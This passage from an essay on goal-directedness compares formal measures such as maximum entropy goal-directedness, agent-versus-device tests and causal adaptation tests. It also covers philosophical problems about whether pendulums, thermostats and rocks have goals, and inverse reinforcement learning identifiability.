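If the observer doesn't know which utility function to test, MEG is the highest score of any function in a chosen set. This is easy to find for the mouse in the corridor because, ignoring differences of scale, there are only three possible functions: one that gives higher utility to getting the cheese, one that gives higher utility to missing it, and one that gives both the same utility. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network along with *β*. This search can stop at a function that isn't the best, so the score it finds is only a lower limit on the true MEG.

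### Two tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

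One experiment tested policies that act at random between 10% and 90% of the time and otherwise choose the best action. With 10% random actions, the score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 nats. It fell to 0.2 with 50% and was below 0.01 from 70% upwards. When the researchers searched for the utility function that predicted best, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. A nearly random policy has no goal by this measure, whichever utility function the observer tries.

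The other experiment used only optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and down the last column. The table gives the scores in nats.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

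The score for the true reward drops by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly with the fourth. MacDermott and colleagues say it drops because more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of optimisation. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the true reward does, even though the policy is optimal for it.

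In the one-square case, the search found a function that scored 34.3, but the true reward scored 37.8. A complete search over functions of the agent's position should have found one that scored at least 37.8, so the neural network search probably missed the best function.

In one experiment, an optimal policy with a one-square goal scored 37.8 for the true reward, while in another, the policy with 10% random actions scored only 2.4. The gap is probably due to how MEG models mistakes. A policy governed by *β* makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but when an agent acts at random one time in ten, its random moves are as likely to take it towards the cliff as on a harmless detour. Accounting for these moves requires lowering *β* until the model predicts the good moves badly too. If this explanation is right, the score depends on what kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how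 many.

These tests are small, and the researchers knew in advance what each policy was optimising. The measure mostly behaved as intended, but the tests don't show how well it would work on a system whose goals are in dispute.

### Skill and effort

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not care much about cheese. MEG is 0.19 in both cases. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that earlier measures, including MEG, do not separate goal-directedness from ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a simpler measure with the same problem, the share of an agent's moves that are optimal. That share fell as the grids grew larger and had more obstacles, but it would also fall if the agent wanted the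 goal just as much and found the route harder to work out.

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has. They take its average performance, subtract the performance of random choice, and divide by the largest improvement over random choice that its abilities allow:

(actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

Suppose a mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time averages 0.6, and a mouse that moves at random averages zero. If the first mouse's sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, 0.6 is the best average it can achieve, so it scores 1. If its sense of smell is perfect, it could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.6.

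This measure is closer to what people mean when they say that someone is really trying. But the observer has to know what the system can do, which Everitt and colleagues estimate by testing it on separate parts of the task. The measure also no longer tracks how well a goal predicts behaviour, since a weak but willing mouse gets the highest score even though its goal predicts only 80% of its turns.

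### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. A stronger one would be a rule that predicts behaviour without involving a goal, such as "the robot always stops on square 12". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built a test around such rules in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a "device" when it is described by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" when it is described by what it optimises. The test starts with even odds between the two descriptions and uses Bayes' rule to update those odds on the system's behaviour.

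Each side of the comparison is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses are rules that choose the next move from the kind of square ahead and the last move made. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules before allowing for errors. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons and takes the best available move except for some unknown fraction of the time. The agent mixture averages over the possible values of this fraction.

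When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than a hundred million to one. They also favoured it when the triangle followed the walls, because the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts everything the triangle did. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They still strongly favoured the agent hypothesis when a triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

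Whether the agent or the device hypothesis predicts better depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. In one run, the triangle changed direction partway and went to the green balloon. The device hypothesis predicted this path better if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but the agent hypothesis predicted it far better if agents could occasionally switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer and say so in their subtitle.

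Their test also has no category for a system that isn't usefully described as either an agent or a device. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Yet both hypotheses predicted the moves worse than chance. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have given a log loss of about 138.6 nats, compared with 141.6 for the device hypothesis and 144.1 for the agent hypothesis. MEG, by contrast, would give a policy that chooses at random a score of zero.

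Choosing fair starting odds is also hard. One option is to consider every possible program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs can work out what an agent would do, which limits how much the agent hypothesis can outperform the device hypothesis. If the observer also penalises devices for the time they take to compute, but doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. This is a reasonable fix, but it shows how much the result can depend on the penalties the observer chooses.

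*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, the test is not very informative when behaviour is very simple. In the corridor, "turn towards the smell" is about as short as "get the cheese", so the agent hypothesis has almost no advantage. Second, the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be ideal for some outcome. The paper's example is a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe.

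### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues instead propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In one example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it in 70% of trials by heading right and in 30% by heading left. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, heading left becomes the better way to end up on the right. A mouse that is after the cheese should switch once it has learned about the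 change, but a mouse that just likes heading right won't.

The experimenter has to make the change last over many trials so that the mouse has a chance to learn. A single unexpected slip would not show whether the mouse can adapt.

The same method can distinguish an end from a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that changes one feature of the environment at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the system's policy changes. They prove that the procedure correctly identifies the decisions and what they are for, but only under strong assumptions that real mice and experimenters fall well short of meeting. For example, the proof assumes that every agent responds to each change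 with its best possible policy, and that the experimenter can impose any rule connecting a variable to its causes.

Kenton and colleagues' criterion for agency is stricter than persistence. A thermostat compensates for an open window by running the boiler for longer, but it keeps following the same rule. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner, so that when the room gets cold, the thermostat increases the cooling and makes the room colder. An existing thermostat can't adapt to this, so it is not an agent by their criterion, even when it is working properly with a heater. On the predictive definition, it has a goal for as long as it is connected to the heater.

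Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently to control an air conditioner. Similarly, a trained system with a fixed policy usually isn't an agent by their criterion, but the training process that produced it is. This can seem to attribute the goal to the wrong system. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move needs to know the program's goal, even if the program could never learn a new game.

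MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on the observer labelling some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules by which other variables behave. The same situation can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. They also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the predictive definition allows for degrees. However, MEG measures prediction only in the conditions in which the observer tests the system, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying MEG in altered environments might combine the strengths of both approaches.

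| Method | What the observer needs | What it compares the goal with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | The policy or a record of behaviour, a choice of decisions and outcomes, and an environment in which to try other policies | Random choice | A score of zero or more |
| Use of abilities (Everitt and colleagues) | The task's reward and an estimate of the system's abilities | Random choice at one end, full use of abilities at the other | A ratio, with 1 for full effort |
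| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | A record of inputs and actions, a set of possible goals, a model of the environment, and starting odds | Rules that respond to inputs without a goal | The probability that the system is an agent |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | The system's policy in many altered environments, each of which it has had a chance to learn | A policy that stays the same | Yes or no, and what the decisions are for |

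### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with three awkward cases, all of which concern an agent's influence. In one, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Since no strategy gets any cheese, every strategy is equally good, and they argue that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

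That conclusion doesn't fit the formula. With no cheese to find, the only model policy is random choice, so every mouse scores zero, even one that moves purposefully up and down. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote but argue that it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, because no behaviour could score higher there. They are right on this narrower point. A mouse has had a fair test only if it could have scored above zero. If it could have scored 0.69 and still scored zero, it has shown no sign of wanting cheese. The cat at the empty mousehole has the same problem. Anyone who reports a MEG of zero should therefore also report the highest possible score.

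They next replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move at all, and accept that the zero-influence result may already deal with the problem. It does if the observer gives the stone only one option, since ln 1 is zero, or lets it "choose" left or right with no effect on where it ends up. But an observer could also describe the stone as choosing among left, right and staying put, as though the first two would move it. A stone that always "chose" to stay would then score ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, for the goal of remaining where it is. The result therefore rules out goal-directed stones only if the causal model is accurate about what the stone could have done.

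In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how we formalise the situation and what we mean by affecting the utility. They have a point about the wording of the theorem, which requires no causal path from the mouse's decision to its utility. An observer might draw such a path, because the mouse's turn affects its position on the way. But the score is still zero, because every policy earns the same expected utility and random choice is again the only model policy. How we describe the situation matters only if it changes the outcome being tested. For example, if the utility function also depends on the route, a mouse that always enters the black hole from the left can score 0.69 for the goal of entering from the left.

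Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure might handle these cases better because it takes the system's abilities into account. But in all three cases, the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and the result is undefined. An undefined result may be better than a zero that people could mistake for a finding. To learn whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole, an experimenter would have to open a way out and see whether the mouse takes it.

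They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one turns away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best move for each depends on how the other makes its decisions. MEG can still score one mouse if the observer treats the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score applies only while the other mouse keeps to that policy.

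## Does the definition give goals to pendulums and rocks?

A pendulum with friction shows both plasticity and persistence, Nagel's two marks of a goal-directed system. So do a marble in a bowl and most other things that settle into a steady state. Bedau calls the task of excluding them the equilibrium problem. Nagel thought that if nearly every process counted as goal-directed, the concept would be superfluous.

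The predictive definition faces the same problem, since we can predict a pendulum's behaviour very well by assuming its goal is to come to rest at the bottom. Dennett gave an even simpler example, a lectern that supposedly wants above all to stay where it is. Ascribing this desire to a lectern, or to a rock, predicts its behaviour perfectly.

One way to exclude pendulums and rocks is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. Bedau objects that there are surely undiscovered living things that have goals, even though those goals interest no one. Caring where a marble ends up also doesn't give the marble a goal.

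### Nagel's condition and its successors

Other repairs start from the idea that a pendulum is too simple to have a goal. Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that at any moment, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau works through the possibilities.

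Perhaps any two independent variables are enough. This test excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. A pendulum that hangs from a balloon would also pass, because gravity on the bob varies as air pressure moves the balloon up and down. Neither change seems to bring the pendulum closer to having a goal. Most real pendulums would pass too, since their length, mass or air resistance varies a little.

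A stricter version requires two independent forces that restore the target state. The kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in a mammal's blood meet this condition, while the rubber and balloon pendulums fail it because only gravity pulls the bob back. But a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but Bedau argues that the kidneys and muscles aren't coordinated either, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

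Another approach requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. A pendulum fails this requirement because the two forces balance. But any goal-directed system in good working order fails it too, because it matches each disturbance with a correction. Nagel therefore made an exception for a balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects it, the spread of the arms no longer depends on the engine's speed, so the laws of nature alone don't tie the two together. Bedau replies that a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on the structure of the system, since nothing brings the marble back if someone shatters the bowl.

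The last condition, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum in a gravity-free chamber. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a second pendulum, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal link is now indirect and complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal. Bedau concludes that value is what equilibrium systems lack, because their behaviour need not benefit anything.

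Heylighen and Joslyn propose a different criterion in *Goal-directedness*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica. They argue that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system has to work to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This excludes the pendulum and the lectern and includes the thermostat. But an electric heater left on all winter also uses energy to keep a room warm, and in steady weather the room returns to the same temperature after a draught. To exclude the heater, we would have to require that the system adjust its work in response to deviations, which reintroduces feedback.

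Bedau's cases are a stronger objection to Nagel's definition than to the predictive one. Nagel's conditions concern the number and arrangement of a system's causes, and we can always add causes to a pendulum. The predictive definition depends on whether supposing a goal improves the prediction. A magnet changes how the bob moves, but someone who knows about the magnet can't predict the motion any better by supposing that the bob wants to be near it.

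### Bennett's condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a test closer to this in *Cognitive ethology* (1983). He held that we may explain behaviour by a goal if the goal unites a class of events that no single mechanical generalisation covers. If one mechanical generalisation does cover them all, he held that we should prefer it, because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely. He thought the same might be true even if it took two or three mechanical generalisations to cover them.

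In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett calls this the unity condition and applies it to a thermostat. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70. This explains everything we might explain by saying the thermostat tries to keep the room close to 68, so Bennett rejects the goal explanation as false. He reasons the same way about a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. If we found that one simple mechanism linked the tongue's movement to the fly's position, he thinks we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!"

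Bennett describes a mechanical generalisation as one that links a single sensory kind of input, such as a particular smell, to a single motor kind of output, such as a particular use of certain muscles, allowing for a few adjustable settings. No such rule covers an animal that looks for food in many ways, because all its inputs share is that each is evidence of a way to get food, and all its movements share is that they are likely to get it. We can still predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow".

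Bennett also describes how to test for a goal when a simple rule seems to fit. Suppose an animal makes the same movement whenever it notices a certain smell. The smell usually means that a leopard is near, and the movement usually gets the animal away. An experimenter could give the animal other signs of a leopard, or put it where it needs a different movement to escape. If it still escapes, perhaps after some chances to learn, the goal of avoiding leopards predicts its behaviour in cases where the smell rule cannot.

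Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the existence of such a mechanism matters, whether or not anyone knows about it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett answered that the creature passes the test if many different clues set off that one movement. If only one kind of stimulus does, he sees no strong reason to say that the creature has thoughts and wants about flies.

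The regulation of water in a mammal's blood is a more awkward case for Bennett. At least in Nagel's simplified version, a short rule linking the water's concentration to the activity of the kidneys and muscles seems to cover the whole process. Like the thermostat, the system would then fail the unity condition, although Nagel and Bedau both treat it as a clear case of goal-directedness.

### Physics as the baseline

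Bennett's condition amounts to a choice of baseline predictor. He compares the goal with the best single mechanical rule, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare it with random choice. The baseline can determine whether a pendulum counts as having a goal.

Suppose an observer divides a pendulum's widest arc into 32 equal segments and predicts which one the bob will be in an hour from now. A blind guess gives each segment the same probability, so its loss is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. An observer who supposes that the bob is aiming for its lowest point gives the bottom segment a probability of 99%, and the loss is about 0.01 bits if the bob is there. Assuming this goal reduces the loss almost as much as the dock hypothesis did for the cleaning robot.

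A third observer assumes only that gravity pulls the bob down and friction slows it. This observer also gives the bottom segment a 99% probability, so the goal's advantage disappears. Two seconds after release, when the bob is still swinging across the middle 16 segments, the goal predicts its position less well than physics does. The goal doesn't specify where in the swing the bob will be, so the second observer spreads the probability evenly and loses 4 bits. The third can calculate the position from the pendulum's length and starting point.

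| What the observer supposes | Loss after an hour (bits) | Loss after two seconds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The bob aims for the lowest point | 0.01 | 4 |
| Gravity and friction act on the bob | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Moving the robot's dock helped show whether the robot had a goal or a habit, but pushing the pendulum can't show whether it has a goal or is only responding to gravity, because it would swing back either way. An obstacle is a better test. If a marble rolls onto a small ledge on the side of the bowl, it stays there, even if a short detour would take it to the bottom. Physics predicts this, but a goal of reaching the bottom does not. For the lectern and the rock, "it stays put unless something moves it" predicts everything that the supposed desire does. Dennett dismissed the lectern for much the same reason, that ascribing the desire adds no predictive power.

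A mechanical rule also predicts the thermostat's behaviour better than its goal does. When the room is at 68 degrees, we can't tell from the goal of keeping it there whether the boiler is on. We can tell from Bennett's rule, provided we know whether the temperature last reached 66 or 70.

The baseline can't include unlimited physics, however, because a perfect physicist could predict people without mentioning goals, and then nothing would have one. We therefore have to limit how long or laborious the rival prediction may be, but under any such limit Bedau's contraption seems to have a goal. Tracing its causes from the waterfall to the bridge is laborious, whereas "the bob will settle near the magnet" is short. But this short prediction only names an end state, like "the robot stops on square 12". A goal hypothesis must also let us work out what the system will do from what the target requires.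 Asking what the contraption should do to bring its bob to rest doesn't help us predict it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

There is a formal version of the same problem. It comes from a debate about coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent will do worse by its own standards unless it acts as though it maximises expected utility. Some people concluded that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this doesn't follow, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system that always acts the same way after the same history, we can define:

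*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the system does after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Under a function that rewards whatever a system does, the system earns 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would earn less. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Its behaviour is optimal for such a function, even though it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible and wouldn't stop anyone from switching it off. A rock likewise maximises the function that rewards whatever rocks do.

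Ronny Fernandez accepts this argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, but thinks the important question is whether treating a system as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and print whichever action maximises the robot's utility function. The second program would be longer and no more accurate. Fernandez compares the utility function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and "she did it", which can be fitted to any event afterwards but doesn't help anyone predict one.

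Fernandez distinguishes between predicting efficiently in time and in length. We can predict a chess program's move far more quickly by asking which move would win than by working through its code on paper. Efficiency in time depends on the observer's abilities. Efficiency in length depends on the programming language, because it is measured by the shortest program that makes the prediction, though changing the language alters that length by at most a fixed constant. The constant hardly matters for an animal that someone has watched for years, but it could determine whether a thermostat counts as having a goal, since a line or two can describe a thermostat with or without one.

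Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry that it will take over the world. His point was about danger, but it is also a reason not to let the baseline depend on what each observer knows. A better baseline is the best simple rule there is, even if the laptop's owner doesn't know it. For example, "it slows down when the memory is full" probably predicts more of the laptop's behaviour than "it hates deadlines" does.

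Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers Shah differently, arguing that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. This claim is about what systems will become, so it requires a definition on which some systems are less goal-directed than others. Shah's utility function does not distinguish between systems in this way, because it makes them all equally optimal.

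### Ruling out invented goals

One defence is to penalise complicated goals. Suppose a robot makes 100 choices between left and right by tossing a coin, and an observer then writes a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence. The function fits every choice, which saves 100 bits over guessing, but specifying the sequence also takes 100 bits, so the observer gains nothing. By contrast, picking out the cleaning robot's dock from 64 squares takes only 6 bits, and the dock hypothesis saves about 5.4 bits per run, so after two runs it has saved more bits than it took to specify.

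The penalty also rules out a goal for the twitching robot, because a utility function only adds length to the rule "twitch". But it can also rule out real goals that are complicated. Someone's idea of a good life might take many pages to specify, and using it to predict a short record of their behaviour wouldn't save enough bits to offset that length.

MacDermott and colleagues use a different defence. They leave the system's own actions out of the utility function. They acknowledge that if actions were included and the set of utility functions were rich enough, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little.

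But the score then depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. If the utility function can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the score is zero, because the function predicts the mouse's turns no better than chance. If it can depend on which end of the corridor the mouse reaches, the score is 0.69 nats, the maximum. The mouse's position is an outcome, but it shows exactly which way the mouse turned, as footprints or a log file would. MacDermott and colleagues add that the score can also change with how finely the observer divides a variable.

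The score also depends on which variable we treat as the decision. Suppose each moment of a pendulum's swing counts as a choice between left and right, and success means being nearer the lowest point. If the "choice" is the direction of movement, the bob approaches the lowest point about half the time, so its score is close to zero. If the "choice" is the direction of the force on the bob, the force points toward the lowest point practically every time, so the score is close to 0.69 nats per choice. Saying that a pendulum has only one option at each moment would reduce its score to zero, but it would do the same to a thermostat, which at 60 degrees also has only one option in that sense.

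The third defence is to require the goal to predict behaviour in new conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. This test rules out the goal invented for the coin-tossing robot. An observer who gives 99% to each choice in the recorded sequence loses only about 1.5 bits on the original 100 choices. Using the same predictions on the next 100, the observer would lose about 333 bits on average, compared with 100 for guessing.

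Shah's function is harder to rule out this way, because it includes what the system would do after every possible history. If the twitching robot is deterministic, the function's predictions are always right. But nobody could write the function without already knowing everything the robot would do, so there is nothing left to predict. The test is meaningful only if the observer chooses a goal after seeing just some of the behaviour.

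The new conditions also have to be fair. Bennett points out that he could decide to reward an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal wouldn't do this unless it had some way of finding out about the arrangement, so its failure wouldn't show that it didn't want the reward.

None of the three defences excludes the pendulum, because its supposed goal is simple, concerns an outcome rather than an action, and predicts what happens after a new push. A baseline that includes elementary physics does exclude it.

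### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, used a bottle cap to criticise a different kind of definition. On that definition, a system optimises for something if there is more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly rearranged. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill, so the cap counts as an optimiser. Filan thinks it is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

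The predictive definition handles the bottle cap well. While the bottle stands on a shelf, we can predict that the water will stay in either by giving the cap the goal of keeping it there or by describing the cap as rigid and tightly fitting. If someone unscrews the cap or drills a hole in it, the description still predicts what will happen, but the goal would lead us to expect, wrongly, that the cap will resist or plug the leak. One reader of Fernandez's piece replied that a bottle cap does have a goal, because someone made it to keep things in, but that purpose is the maker's.

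Filan's other example is his liver, which has no such short description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so under the definition he rejects, it optimises his bank balance. Under the predictive definition it doesn't, because assuming it has this goal barely helps us predict how it will respond to a glass of wine.

Filan also worries about defining an optimiser as something we can't usefully predict mechanically, since someone with a program's source code can predict it that way. Flint's program for finding the square root of two is an example. Its few lines of code determine every step, so a mechanical description is short and complete. But knowing the target still saves time, because we can predict that the program will reach 1.414 without working through the steps. Fernandez's two kinds of efficiency therefore seem to conflict. A defender of the definition could reply that the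 code is itself a procedure for reducing an error, so the shortest prediction already involves the goal. The defender would then need a way to tell which predictions involve a goal.

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite problem, in which optimisers fail the test of making a difference. Filan adapts thought experiments about people who are responsible for what they do even though they could not have done otherwise. A thermostat with a backup is a simple example. If the backup starts only when someone removes the first thermostat, the first one's switching still affects the temperature, and MEG can detect its goal. But if the backup instantly corrects every mistake, the room stays equally warm whatever the first thermostat does. The first thermostat's MEG for the room's temperature is zero, even though it works as before. An experimenter would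 have to disconnect the backup to detect its goal.

### Thermostats and degrees

Another option is to accept that a thermostat has a goal, but only in a thin sense. Bennett allows for degrees: a goal explanation is fully legitimate when the behaviour involves thousands of mechanisms, and "so-so" in many intermediate cases. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he adds that some things don't qualify even to a small degree, and he thinks thermostats are among them. Bedau thinks that having a goal differs in kind from merely seeming to have one, since no amount of added complexity gives a pendulum a goal.

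Nagel's worry about a concept that covers nearly everything is less serious if having goals is a matter of degree. Every object has a temperature, and measuring temperature is still useful. But a measure of goal-directedness must score a mouse well above a pendulum, and one that compares a goal's predictions with random guessing may not.

Someone who has never looked inside a thermostat can predict its behaviour better by supposing it has a goal than by guessing, so the thermostat has a goal in this thin sense. But supposing a goal doesn't improve predictions for someone who knows the switching rule. Nor does it help someone who can predict a pendulum with elementary physics, so prediction alone gives little reason to call the thermostat more goal-directed than the pendulum. That claim needs another reason, such as Heylighen and Joslyn's point that a thermostat has to work to hold its target.

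The ranking changes if the thermostat becomes more versatile. Dennett imagined one that could also see people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the mechanical description longer, while "it keeps the room warm" stays the same length and covers more of what the device does. Unlike Bedau's additions to the pendulum, which only give it more causes, these give the thermostat more ways to reach the same target. The goal eventually becomes the better predictor, though there may be no exact point at which this happens.

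## If several goals predict equally well, which one does the system have?

Suppose a mouse has headed for the cheese in each of a hundred trials. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. All of these goals predict that it would head for the cheese every time.

Rajcic and Søgaard add many more candidates. The mouse may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. It may want the whole cheese or only the protein in it. More generally, they ask how we can tell whether a system's goal is described by a given list of conditions or by that list plus one more. A tennis player, for example, may want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin.

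An experimenter can answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece while the mouse is on its way, putting bread at the other end of the corridor, or feeding the mouse before the trial. If a full mouse still runs for the cheese, it probably isn't trying to end its hunger. But no number of trials can rule out every goal with extra conditions. If none of the hundred trials used a green plate, "cheese that isn't on a green plate" predicts them as well as "cheese" does, and testing a green plate would still leave other colours untested. A penalty for complicated goals favours "cheese", because the extra condition hasn't improved any prediction so far.

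Other questions may have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether someone with the goal of obtaining cheese would achieve that goal by being granted the legal rights to the cheese. The question makes sense for a shopper, but nothing a mouse does could help answer it.

### Means and ends

The mouse ends its hunger by eating the cheese, so one of the candidate goals is a means to another. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about cases like this. Suppose that a system's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through an earlier one, so that once we know the earlier outcome, the decisions tell us nothing more about the later one. If we score each outcome by the utility function that predicts best, then:

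MEG for the later outcome ≤ MEG for the earlier outcome

We can turn any utility function over the later outcome into one over the earlier outcome by giving each possible earlier outcome the average utility it leads to. The new function values every policy exactly as the old one did, so it predicts equally well. But other functions over the earlier outcome may predict better.

For example, suppose a mouse chooses among three doors. One has cheese behind it, one has bread, and one has nothing, and someone shuffles the contents before each trial. The mouse can smell what is behind each door, the two foods are equally filling, and it always chooses the cheese. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants to be full can rule out the empty door but must give the other two equal probability, so the goal of being full scores ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41 nats. The goal of getting cheese predicts every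 choice and scores ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the mouse chose cheese and bread equally often, the best goal defined by food would also score 0.41 nats, which ties with the goal of being full. The goal of being full can never score higher than the best goal defined by food.

A high score for a means therefore doesn't show that the system wants it for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues call these means "pseudo-terminal goals" because they look just like final goals. The theorem is also useful to an observer who can't wait long. If a system is directed at something next week and can affect it only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as directed at tomorrow's state.

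In the corridor, the theorem applies only if the earlier outcome includes the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, because we can't tell from the mouse's position alone whether it got the cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time, so it scores zero for reaching a particular end, even though it scores 0.69 nats for getting the cheese.

To distinguish an end from a means, an experimenter has to break the link between them, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse's position and the cheese. For hunger, they could offer something that tastes like cheese but has no food value. A mouse that wants only to end its hunger should lose interest once it learns that eating this doesn't help.

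### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer from a system's behaviour what reward function it is maximising. A reward function is a utility function that awards points step by step. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe a key difficulty they call degeneracy, which is that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a function that gives zero for everything. Every action is then equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

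The predictive definition excludes the zero reward function, because a system that is indifferent to everything might do anything, so assigning it that goal predicts nothing. Ng and Russell use a similar remedy, looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

But many functions still tie even if we require them to predict well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. Suppose the cleaning robot has four possible moves on each of its 64 squares, so that a reward for every move on every square requires 256 numbers. Suppose also that an observer knows exactly how likely the robot is to make each move and how strongly it favours better moves. The four probabilities on a square must add up to one, so they provide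 only three independent numbers per square, or 192 in all. The observer can choose any values for the other 64 numbers, and some reward function with those values will predict the robot's behaviour on this floor perfectly.

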